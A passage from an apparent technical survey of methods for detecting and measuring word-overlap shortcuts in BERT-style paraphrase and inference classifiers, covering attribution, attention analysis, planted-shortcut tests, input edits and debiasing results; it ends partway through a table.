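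Pairwise attribution can tell these classifiers apart. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee apply integrated gradients to its own output, to measure how much feature j affects the importance of feature i. For two different features, the resulting score, called an Integrated Hessian, is

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

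Each feature also has a score Γ_ii for its own effect, and all the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the sum (x₁ + x₂)/2, the second derivative is zero, so the pair's score is zero. For the product x₁x₂, the second derivative is 1 and the integral is 1/4. This value is counted once for each order of the pair, so the pair receives half of the output. The other half goes to the two words' own scores, even though neither occurrence has any effect without the other. A pairwise score can therefore be nonzero for a match but understate its effect.

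Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method on a sentiment task with the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT correctly classified it as positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified the sentence as negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

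Pairwise methods for text differ mainly in how they handle the number of pairs. Two sentences with 40 tokens in total have 1,600 ordered token pairs. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) describes two methods used in question answering. Archipelago masks almost everything except the words being examined, so the remaining input can be nonsense. Attention attribution applies a version of integrated gradients to the links between tokens inside the network.

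*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) presents a method for explaining sentence similarity predictions. It produces a matrix that scores each pairing of a token in one sentence with a token in the other. In a pilot study, a few token pairs could dominate a prediction. The method explains models that encode the two sentences separately and compare the results, whereas the BERT classifiers discussed here read both sentences together. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the exact version of the method requires fine-tuning the model, but an approximate version works on existing models.

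Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, designed a method for classifiers that read both sentences together, and they applied it to BERT on QQP. It first picks about ten important words, then learns to sort them into groups that span both sentences. It repeatedly keeps one group, masks the rest and checks whether the prediction survives. A word's final score is

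θ = Σ_g P(word is in group g) × P(group g is the important one)

This avoids scoring every pair. But θ is again one number per word, so any information about matches is in the groups rather than the final scores.

To measure reliance on overlap, one could add up the pairwise scores for identical words in the two sentences and divide by the total. A large value would not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, because recognizing paraphrases correctly also requires noticing which words match. A more informative test would compare true paraphrases with word-swapped non-paraphrases. In the good-and-bad-person pair, a classifier that ignores word order would treat the appearance of "bad" in both questions as evidence for "paraphrase", although the word describes a different state in each.

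The strength of interactions between words inside a model is a poor substitute for attribution. *R-DEIM Net* (2026), which presents a new paraphrase model, measured the share of the interaction between two questions that fell on words in corresponding positions. That share correlated only weakly (0.335) with the predicted probability that the questions were duplicates.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

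All these methods produce scores, but different methods often disagree about the same prediction. In a sentiment example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from a fourth. To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts in BERT and LSTM classifiers (an LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word). The data came from two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments, and there were three kinds of shortcut:

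- Single token: one added token determines the label.
- Token in context: the token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They added examples with planted tokens to each dataset, making it 20% larger, and trained one model on the mixture and one on the original data. On test examples where only the shortcut predicted the label, the models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7%, and the models trained on the original data scored 50%. This confirmed that the planted tokens determined the predictions, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens first.

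The table gives precision, the share of the highest-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. Each range covers the three datasets, and all results are for BERT.

| Attribution method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
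| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

Integrated gradients with the common zero baseline sometimes ranked the planted token first in only 29% of examples, although that token determined every label. Using the length of the gradient worked far better. The methods ranked differently on LSTM classifiers, where integrated gradients usually found single tokens and the gradient's length often missed one of the two tokens in a pair. Completeness therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will find the word that matters. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

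These results affect how much weight the earlier studies deserve. Du, Yan and colleagues used LIME, which is reliable for single words if it makes enough altered copies. Dhayalkar multiplied the gradient by the input, which for BERT gave the same precision as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Dhayalkar also ignored the sign of the scores, which may have helped. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also used a zero baseline, but on an LSTM placed on top of BERT, so neither set of results applies directly to their study.

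Of the three shortcuts, the ordered pair is the closest to the word-order problem in PAWS. Highlighting both words doesn't show that their order matters, and someone would have to swap them to find out. Bastings and colleagues left out overlap because they consider highlighted words a poor way to show such an abstract feature.

Their tests also cover only models that use the shortcut. After successful debiasing, the shortcut is still in the input, but the model no longer relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both cases in image classification. One of their planted shortcuts was a small text tag that marked one class.

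They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for one that did not. The difference was larger on hand X-rays, at 0.67 and 0.46. If text attributions behave the same way, a shortcut word could keep a high attribution score after debiasing removes its influence.

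The maps helped even less when the shortcut was unknown. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the flawed models with any of the three types of explanation tested. Those who had been told rejected the flawed models only when given a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance, and not when given attribution maps. This weakens the main argument for attribution, that it can reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

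Adebayo and colleagues determined which models relied on the tag without using attributions. They added the tag to images that a model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They counted models that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the tag, and models that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

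## Attention to shared and differing words

Attention weights are easier to obtain than scores from LIME or integrated gradients, because BERT computes them whenever it processes a pair. They control how much information passes to each token from every other token, so they seem to show which words a classifier relies on. Wang and colleagues used attention weights to compare an ordinary paraphrase classifier with one debiased by their method, READ.

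Each layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads. As Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Does BERT Look At?*, each head turns the vector of token i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The attention weight from token i to token j, and the head's output for token i, are

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

In each head, the attention weights from one token add up to 1. If the weight from CLS to "bad" is 0.05, the value vector of "bad" makes up 5% of the weighted average that CLS receives from that head. The classifier's prediction is computed from the final CLS vector, and information about the words reaches CLS only through attention, so the attention weights might indicate which words the prediction depends on.

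However, each term in the sum is a token's weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a weight of 0.02 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.10 if its value vector is five times as long.

Much of the attention also goes to tokens that carry no meaning. In layers 6 to 10 of pretrained BERT, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of it went to the separator tokens. Changing those weights had little effect on the output, so they suspect that a head attends to a separator when its usual function doesn't apply. Attention to separators persists after fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP and six other tasks. In the last layer of the QQP model, the CLS token gave most attention to the separator. Replacing a single head's learned weights with equal weights for every token raised the score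 for some heads on each task, by up to 1.2 points on the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

### How READ changes attention

READ builds on product of experts and adds a similar correction to the attention weights. The main model and the bias-only model share the lower layers of BERT, including the value weights, but each has its own query and key weights and therefore its own attention. After these layers, the main model continues through the rest of BERT, while the bias-only model goes straight to its own classification layers.

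Training computes two predictions for each batch of pairs:

1. The bias-only model predicts the label using its own attention, a_bias, and learns from its own loss.
2. The main model predicts the label using a mixture of the two attentions, a_mixed = 0.9 a_main + 0.1 a_bias. Product of experts combines this prediction with the bias-only one, and the loss on the combination updates the main model but not a_bias or the bias-only prediction.

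At test time only the main model runs, and it uses a_main alone.

The idea is that a_bias already supplies attention to the words the shortcut needs, so a_main can favor the other words. Suppose the bias-only model gives a shared word 8% of its attention and a differing word 2%, and the mixture that best fits the training data gives each 5%. The main attention must then be (5 − 0.1 × 8)/0.9 = 4.7% for the shared word and (5 − 0.1 × 2)/0.9 = 5.3% for the differing one. This difference remains when a_bias is removed at test time.

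### The measurement on PAWS

To check the effect, Wang and colleagues compared the attention from CLS in the last shared layer with that in the same layer of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base. That layer was probably the fourth of twelve, because READ adds 5.3 million parameters during training, which matches the combined size of extra query and key weights for four layers and a second set of classification layers.

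Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens of the 677 PAWS-QQP development pairs into three groups: those in both sentences, those in only one, and the special tokens (CLS and the separators). In their example pair, "how" and "does" are shared, while "one" and "those" differ. They averaged the attention per token in each group. BERT gave a differing token 0.25% less attention than a shared one, and READ gave it 0.27% more. These figures are evidently percentage points of the total attention from CLS. Each model's difference had the same direction for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that this change shows how READ keeps the model from relying too much on overlap.

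The shift is 0.52 points per token. PAWS-QQP pairs average about 35 tokens, so equal weights would give each token a little under 3%. In a pair with two differing tokens, the shift would move about 1% of the attention from CLS in that layer. Wang and colleagues trained READ five times for its scores but give no spread for these averages, so it is unclear whether two ordinary BERT models with different random seeds would differ by as much.

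F1 also changed modestly, rising 2.7 points on PAWS and falling almost four on QQP. Multiplying the bias-only prediction back in at test time raised F1 on QQP from 84.5 to 87.7 but left F1 on PAWS at 44.8, less than a point above a program that always answers "paraphrase".

Nor can the mixing of attention explain the whole shift. Let D be the attention to a differing token minus the attention to a shared one. The mixing formula then gives

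D_main = D_mixed + (D_mixed − D_bias) / 9

If the mixture had kept BERT's value of −0.25, a D_main of +0.27 would require a D_bias of about −4.9. The bias-only model would then have to give each shared token at least 4.9% of its attention, which adds up to more than 100% for a pair with about 30 shared tokens. So the mixture must also have moved towards differing words, perhaps because of the product-of-experts loss or because it came from a different training run.

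### Which words differ in a word-swap pair

The good-and-bad-person pair has no differing words, so the comparison is undefined for it, as it is for most pairs in PAWS-QQP. When Zhang and colleagues built the dataset, annotators accepted 10,699 of the generated Quora sentences unchanged and corrected another 3,626. Swapping alone leaves the same words on both sides, so only a corrected pair can have a differing word. Even if all the corrected pairs had survived the later checks, they would make up about 29% of the final 12,665. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 677 development pairs would contribute to the average for differing words.

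The average for shared words, by contrast, can include all 677. Attention per token is higher in short pairs, so part of BERT's −0.25 could come from a difference in length between the two sets of pairs. The change from BERT to READ is safer to interpret because both models process the same pairs.

A bigger problem is which words differ. Most corrections were minor grammar fixes, such as "a apple" to "an apple", and those words rarely decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the running example, the decisive words are "good" and "bad", which both questions share. A classifier that detected that they had changed places might well attend to them strongly, and this measure would count that as attention to overlap.

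More attention to differing words can also be mistaken for less reliance on overlap. Overlap is high when few words lack a match, so a classifier can estimate it by looking for unmatched words. One that relies more on overlap may therefore attend more to differing words.

The comparison of words may also happen elsewhere in the network. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads, in layers 2 and 4, that gave high weights to words appearing in both sentences, and models for sentence similarity and inference relied on these heads. They found no such interpretation for the heads that mattered on QQP. If earlier layers have already compared tokens with the other sentence, CLS can pick up the result from almost any token, including a separator.

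### Whether attention explains a prediction

These objections belong to a wider dispute over whether attention identifies the words responsible for an output. Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly using LSTMs with a single attention layer, trained on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of word importance, gradients and the change in output after removing a word. The rank correlations were mostly below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Moving that attention to "was" produced the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

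In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had imposed them on one text at a time, which separated the weights from the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This was harder but still possible, and on film reviews one such model had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

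They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes every word separately. The network reached an F1 of 0.905 on film reviews with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original attention therefore picked out words that were useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model used those words.

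Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Measuring reliance requires a faithful explanation. The two papers differ little on whether attention provides one, since Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results are a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation in the attention weights.

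The evidence that attention shows what a model relies on is strongest for sentence-pair tasks. On the inference dataset SNLI, Jain and Wallace found average correlations of 0.43 to 0.44 between attention and the effect of removing a word. On every dataset they tested except SNLI, gradients matched the removal effects considerably better than attention did. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that shuffling the attention weights usually left predictions correct on single texts but not on pairs, and concludes that attention reflects the model's reasoning on pairs.

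That result may not carry over to a single layer of BERT. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading in their LSTMs because each word's vector already contained information about the other words. When they used a simpler network that processed each word on its own, the correlation between attention and gradients on SNLI rose from about 0.4 to between 0.53 and 0.59. Every layer of BERT mixes information from both sentences, so the vector that receives a weight at "bad" in layer 4 can also contain information about other words.

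Later work mostly supports the critics on faithfulness. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that attention weights are only noisy predictors of importance, even for the vectors they are applied to. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to measure word importance when attribution methods exist for that purpose. However, the tests with planted shortcuts showed that those methods can fail badly too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights cannot establish causes without also changing the network and observing the effect.

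Researchers have also tried to get more out of attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices A of all layers up to L:

rollout = Π_{ℓ=1..L} (A^(ℓ) + I) / 2

The identity matrix I represents the part of each token's vector that carries over from one layer to the next. Rollout would address READ's use of a single layer, but it also ignores the value vectors. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a separate model to combine attention patterns so that they match the words people mark as important. This method aims for plausibility, so a classifier that relied on overlap could still produce highlights that people agree with.

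### A control for the attention shift

A further problem with READ is that, unlike an ordinary BERT, it trains attention directly. The shift in attention is therefore partly the debiasing itself, and cannot independently show whether the debiasing worked. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that when training targets the attention weights, BERT can give a word almost no attention and still rely on it.

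A better test would make the same measurement on models debiased only through their outputs, with a loss that does not involve attention. Suitable methods include reweighting, confidence regularization and product of experts without the attention mixture. The test should also estimate R, the measure of reliance. If R fell in these models and attention moved towards differing words by a similar amount, the shift would be a useful sign of lower reliance. If R fell without any shift, measuring attention would not detect the change. A shift that appeared only in READ would most likely be caused by the attention mixture.

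On the inference test HANS, Wang and colleagues report 60.2% accuracy for BERT, 71.2% for End2End and 73.1% for READ. End2End uses the same shared-layer design as READ without mixing attention, though it also reweights examples and adds noise to the internal vectors. So most of READ's gain over BERT on HANS was available without correcting attention directly. Wang and colleagues give no PAWS score for End2End, and they compare attention only between BERT and READ.

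The test would need several ordinary BERT models trained with different seeds, to show how much the measure varies without debiasing. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with eight LSTMs per dataset. On one medical task, attention for patients without the diagnosis varied so much between seeds that a large difference from the original model meant little.

The measurement would also need pairs in which a differing word determines the label, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a bad person become rich?". It should cover the last layer too, because that layer produces the vector the classifier uses. This is possible with READ, which Wang and colleagues found still worked on PAWS when all twelve layers had both sets of attention weights.

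## Naming shortcut features and editing them out of the input

Attribution and attention mostly score single words, so they are poorly suited to word overlap, which depends on both sentences. A more direct approach is to define the shortcut as a feature, meaning a yes-or-no test on a sentence pair, such as "more than half of the words match". Researchers can then count how often the feature occurs with each label, compare a classifier's accuracy on pairs where the feature points to the right label and pairs where it points to the wrong one, and edit the feature out of the input to see whether the prediction changes.

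### A grammar for pairs of questions

Someone usually has to think of a shortcut feature before it can be edited out of the input. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, automated this step with a synchronous grammar, a set of rules that generates two sentences from a single tree. Each leaf pairs a word in one sentence with a word in the other, or with nothing, written ε. For "How do I lose weight?" and "How can I lose weight fast?", the leaves could be how/how, do/can, I/I, lose/lose, weight/weight and ε/fast.

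They fitted the grammar to 65,000 QQP pairs, half of them paraphrases, without using the labels. Parsing two sentences together is slow, so they kept only pairs whose two lengths multiply to less than 225, which covers about 70% of QQP. They then found the most probable tree for each pair and treated every complete subtree, such as the one that generates "lose weight/lose weight", as a yes-or-no feature Z. To rank the features, they computed each one's mutual information with the label Y:

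I(Z; Y) = Σ_z Σ_y p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) ]

Mutual information is the average amount of information that a feature Z gives about the label Y, and it tends to be higher for features that are common as well as predictive. For example, 83% of the pairs that share a popular discussion topic are paraphrases, but only about 3% of pairs have this feature, so its mutual information is about 0.012 bits. Extra words in the second question are less predictive, since 61% of those pairs are non-paraphrases, but more than a third of pairs have them, so their mutual information is higher, at about 0.019 bits.

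Friedman and colleagues grouped the top subtrees by grammatical category and by the label they correlate with. They also fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on the same pairs and measured accuracy on held-out pairs containing each feature.

| Feature | Label it favors | Share of pairs with that label | BERT, consistent / conflicting | RoBERTa, consistent / conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words in the second question | non-paraphrase | 60.7% | 86.8 / 85.1 | 87.8 / 85.5 |
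| Extra words in the first question | non-paraphrase | 61.6% | 85.4 / 86.8 | 86.9 / 86.9 |
| Different question word (why/how) | non-paraphrase | 70.8% | 87.4 / 81.2 | 89.6 / 78.8 |
| Same question word (how/how) | paraphrase | 60.3% | 90.3 / 75.0 | 91.1 / 76.9 |
| How-to questions | paraphrase | 66.2% | 90.3 / 71.2 | 92.3 / 73.0 |
| Shared discussion topic | paraphrase | 82.9% | 98.4 / 56.9 | 96.2 / 66.7 |

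Most of these features are forms of the overlap shortcut, since matched words suggest a paraphrase and unmatched words suggest a non-paraphrase. The topics, which include New Year's resolutions, a third world war and Donald Trump, are less expected. When two questions shared one of these topics but were not paraphrases, BERT was right only 57% of the time. That figure probably comes from fewer than 100 pairs, so it could be off by about ten points.

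The grammar also extracted high-overlap patterns that favor the non-paraphrase label. "How is the word 'wry' used in a sentence?" and the same question about "adduce" share eight of nine words, and pairs of this type were always non-paraphrases. QQP therefore contains some high-overlap non-paraphrases, but a classifier can learn them as fixed templates without learning anything about word order.

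Friedman and colleagues report that accuracy is lower on conflicting pairs for every feature. This is not quite true on QQP, where extra words in the first question made no difference to RoBERTa, and BERT did slightly better on the conflicting pairs. The larger gaps have the same weakness as the HEUR score, which is also an accuracy gap. Two questions about Donald Trump share his name, so the topic feature is partly an overlap feature, and different questions on one topic may simply be hard to tell apart.

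Alignment also added little on QQP. Replacing the topic feature with a cruder one that only checked whether both questions contained the phrases barely changed BERT's accuracies, which were 98.3% and 58.1%. Even checking for the phrases in the second question alone gave accuracies of 98.2% and 68.3%.

### Contrastive pairs built from the grammar

Edits give better evidence of what a classifier uses. Friedman and colleagues made edits only for SNLI, the inference dataset. Each edit adds a shortcut feature to a pair, but the edited pair's correct label is one that the feature does not favor. For example, contrasting adjectives usually signal contradiction in SNLI. One edited pair has the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and the hypothesis "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The correct label is neutral because the colors describe different things.

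The researchers made one or more edited versions of each example that BERT had originally classified correctly. The error rate is the share of examples for which the model predicted the label associated with the shortcut on at least one edited version. They also tested two debiasing methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) repeats training examples that a briefly trained model gets wrong, and DRiFt corrects for a bias-only model, which here sees only the grammar rules used in each pair.

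| Edit (SNLI, BERT-base, three seeds) | Examples | No debiasing | JTT | DRiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "man" with "person" | 389 | 21.8 ± 0.8 | 21.5 ± 0.8 | 13.0 ± 4.1 |
| Add a contrasting adjective | 281 | 71.1 ± 3.8 | 69.7 ± 3.4 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| Add an adjective such as "sad" | 1,470 | 45.6 ± 8.4 | 39.3 ± 7.8 | 29.4 ± 4.5 |

DRiFt clearly reduced two of the error rates but hardly changed the error rate for contrasting adjectives. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the training data has too few exceptions to that pattern. The error rate is also a worst case, because an example with several edited versions gives the classifier several chances to fail.

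A small handmade test was better controlled. In one example, the premise was "a dog running down a white path" and the hypothesis was "a black dog running down a path". BERT wrongly predicted contradiction for nine of ten such pairs. It was right on all 40 control pairs, which used much the same words without the misleading contrast, so odd wording alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

### Edits to QQP pairs

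*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes several relevant edits in its CheckList test suite for QQP. The failure rate is the percentage of cases where the classifier responds incorrectly.

| Edit or test pair | Correct response | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | same prediction | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Swap two neighboring letters | same prediction | 18.2 | 12.0 |
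| Change the same name in both questions | same prediction | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Swap the order of the two questions | same prediction | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Change a name in one question only | non-paraphrase | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Pair a question with a rewording of itself | paraphrase | 69.0 | 25.0 |

Replacing words with synonyms changed 13% of BERT's predictions, and adding a typing error changed 18%. Any disturbance to the input changes some predictions, so the 13% alone doesn't show that BERT relies on shared words. A synonym test also needs a control edit that leaves word overlap unchanged.

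Some of the failures are also the opposite of what the overlap shortcut would produce. One rewording turns "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" into "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?". Every word of the shorter question occurs in the longer one, so the overlap is 1, but BERT failed 69% of these tests.

### Searching for harmful shared words

Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, searched for the edits that do most damage. They used QQP and MRPC, a smaller set of sentence pairs from news, and every edit put the same new word into both sentences. On QQP the search worked as follows:

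1. Start from a test pair. For a paraphrase, use the pair as it is. For a non-paraphrase, join the first question of one pair to the second question of another.
2. List the pairs of positions that may change, leaving out function words. In a paraphrase, both positions must already hold the same word. In a non-paraphrase, they must hold two nouns, two verbs or two adjectives.
3. Put a placeholder at each pair of positions in turn, and keep the 25 versions that most lower the classifier's score for the correct label.
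4. Fill the placeholders with one of 25 words that a pretrained BERT considers likely in both sentences. Again keep the 25 most damaging versions.
5. Stop when the classifier gets the pair wrong, or after five rounds.

In one pair of paraphrased questions, the search changed "purpose of life" to "measure of value" in both. BERT's prediction changed from paraphrase, with 99.4% confidence, to non-paraphrase, with 85.2% confidence.

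Shi and Huang then retrained each model, with about 10% of each batch made up of modified pairs generated against the current version of the model. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on 1,000 pairs per dataset.

| Test pairs | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, original | 89.0 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| QQP, modified | 33.4 | 14.8 | 24.1 |
| QQP, modified, after retraining | 53.0 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
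| MRPC, original | 94.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| MRPC, modified | 45.6 | 2.0 | 23.8 |
| MRPC, modified, after retraining | 81.0 | 93.0 | 87.0 |

Retraining helped BERT a great deal but lowered its accuracy on the full QQP test set slightly, from 91.0% to 90.1%. It helped BiMPM, an older recurrent network, much less, raising its accuracy on modified QQP pairs from 11.1% to 21.4%.

Editing a paraphrase swaps one shared word for another and leaves the overlap unchanged, so a change in overlap can't explain the drop from 89.0% to 33.4%. BERT evidently depends on *which* words the questions share, as the topic feature also suggested. Editing a non-paraphrase raises the overlap while the questions still differ in meaning. This is close to the change that defines R, the measure of reliance, but R is an average over pairs, whereas this search tries up to 625 filled-in versions per round and keeps the most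 harmful. The drop from 99.6% to 14.8% therefore shows that harmful shared words usually exist, but not that a typical increase in overlap has such an effect.

Some of BERT's apparent errors were due to wrong labels. Shi and Huang showed workers 100 modified QQP pairs that BERT had got wrong, and the workers disagreed with the label for 30% of the paraphrases and 12% of the non-paraphrases. Counting BERT as correct on those would raise its accuracy on modified pairs from 24% to about 39%, still a large drop from its accuracy on the original pairs.

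### UNMASK, from a proposed feature to a measured effect

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined discovery, testing and editing in one automated procedure. They applied it mainly to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base trained on MNLI, the inference dataset:

1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled examples and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false. From 5,000 examples it produced 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty tests. Removing duplicates along the way left 172.
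2. **Screen.** Fisher's exact test checks whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance allows, with a correction for the number of tests. The association must also hold in separate data. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
3. **Check conflicting examples.** Among examples that do *not* have the associated label, the model must predict that label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent.
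4. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the label. The Python test confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the old label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
5. **Measure.** For each accepted edit, compute the change in the model's probability for the associated label y:

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

A feature counts as confirmed if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. R is the high-overlap probability minus the low-overlap probability, so Δp for an overlap feature estimates −R.

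| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp, BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Jaccard index above 0.4 | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
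| "Never", "none" or similar in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolute words | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
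| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The three overlap features had the largest effects. The test for "over half of the words shared" is nearly the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to Bandel and colleagues' lexical overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the feature, since the feature with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed for either model. However, that feature had only 27 edited pairs, and its average Δp of −7.4 is almost as large as the −7.9 for ordinary negation, which had 421 pairs. They acknowledge that the test had little power. All six features confirmed for RoBERTa had at least 93 edited pairs, and the four that were not confirmed had at most 78. One of those four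 had almost no effect on RoBERTa, but the other three may have gone unconfirmed partly because there was too little data.

The Python tests also miss some cases. In one accepted edit, GPT-4o changed a hypothesis that "no one knows" a style of temple building to one that temples "cannot" use the style because it "is unknown". The new version still contains a negation, but the test for negation returns false because its word list includes "can't" and not "cannot".

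### Sentiment words, which the procedure did not confirm

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT-base on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" passed the statistical screen easily, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to edit, and the procedure confirmed none of them. The average Δp was −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB.

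R measures whether the prediction depends on particular sentiment words when the opinion stays fixed, and the result shows that it does not. The edited review has to remain negative, so it must express the same opinion in other words, and an IMDB review has about 230 words in which to do so. BERT may still use the word "terrible", and attribution methods would probably give it a high score in the same reviews.

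Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome because reviews express their labels through sentiment words. The same reasoning should apply to insults in toxic comments, but the procedure confirmed all ten features there. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Perhaps removing the insults makes a comment less toxic even when the checker accepts the edit.

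They then debiased the IMDB model against the eight unconfirmed features anyway:

| Method | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 92.07 | 91.41 | 87.84 | 78.95 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 91.85 | 90.66 | 88.99 | 75.28 |
| SCER | 92.02 | 91.77 | 87.61 | 80.10 |
| LEACE | 72.22 | 79.94 | 84.17 | 62.75 |

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the classification layer, using data balanced by feature and label. SCER adds a penalty during training. Neither changed IMDB accuracy much, and results on the other datasets were mixed. LEACE, which erases the features' directions from the internal representation, lowered IMDB accuracy by 20 points. These results come from a single seed, but they give no reason to debias against a feature that has not passed the edit test.

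### The shift before and after debiasing

For the inference task, Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edit measurement on debiased BERT models. On average over the confirmed features, DFR and a version that fine-tunes the whole model each reduced the size of Δp by 62%, and product of experts reduced it by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across three seeds.

The methods rank differently by accuracy on HANS, the overlap challenge set. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, ordinary BERT scored 9.5%, fully fine-tuned DFR 27.2% and product of experts 54.3%. DFR on the classification layer alone reduced Δp as much as any method, but it did not improve robustness and lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points.

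The mismatch arises partly because the two measures use different pairs. The edited pairs for the overlap features are entailments, so Δp measures how much the model's confidence in a correct answer depends on overlap. The HANS pairs in question are non-entailments, where overlap leads to a wrong answer. R is defined separately for each meaning relation, and debiasing can lower one value of R without lowering the other.

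Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found evidence of this difference. They trained BERT-base on MNLI, tested it on SNLI, and sorted the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
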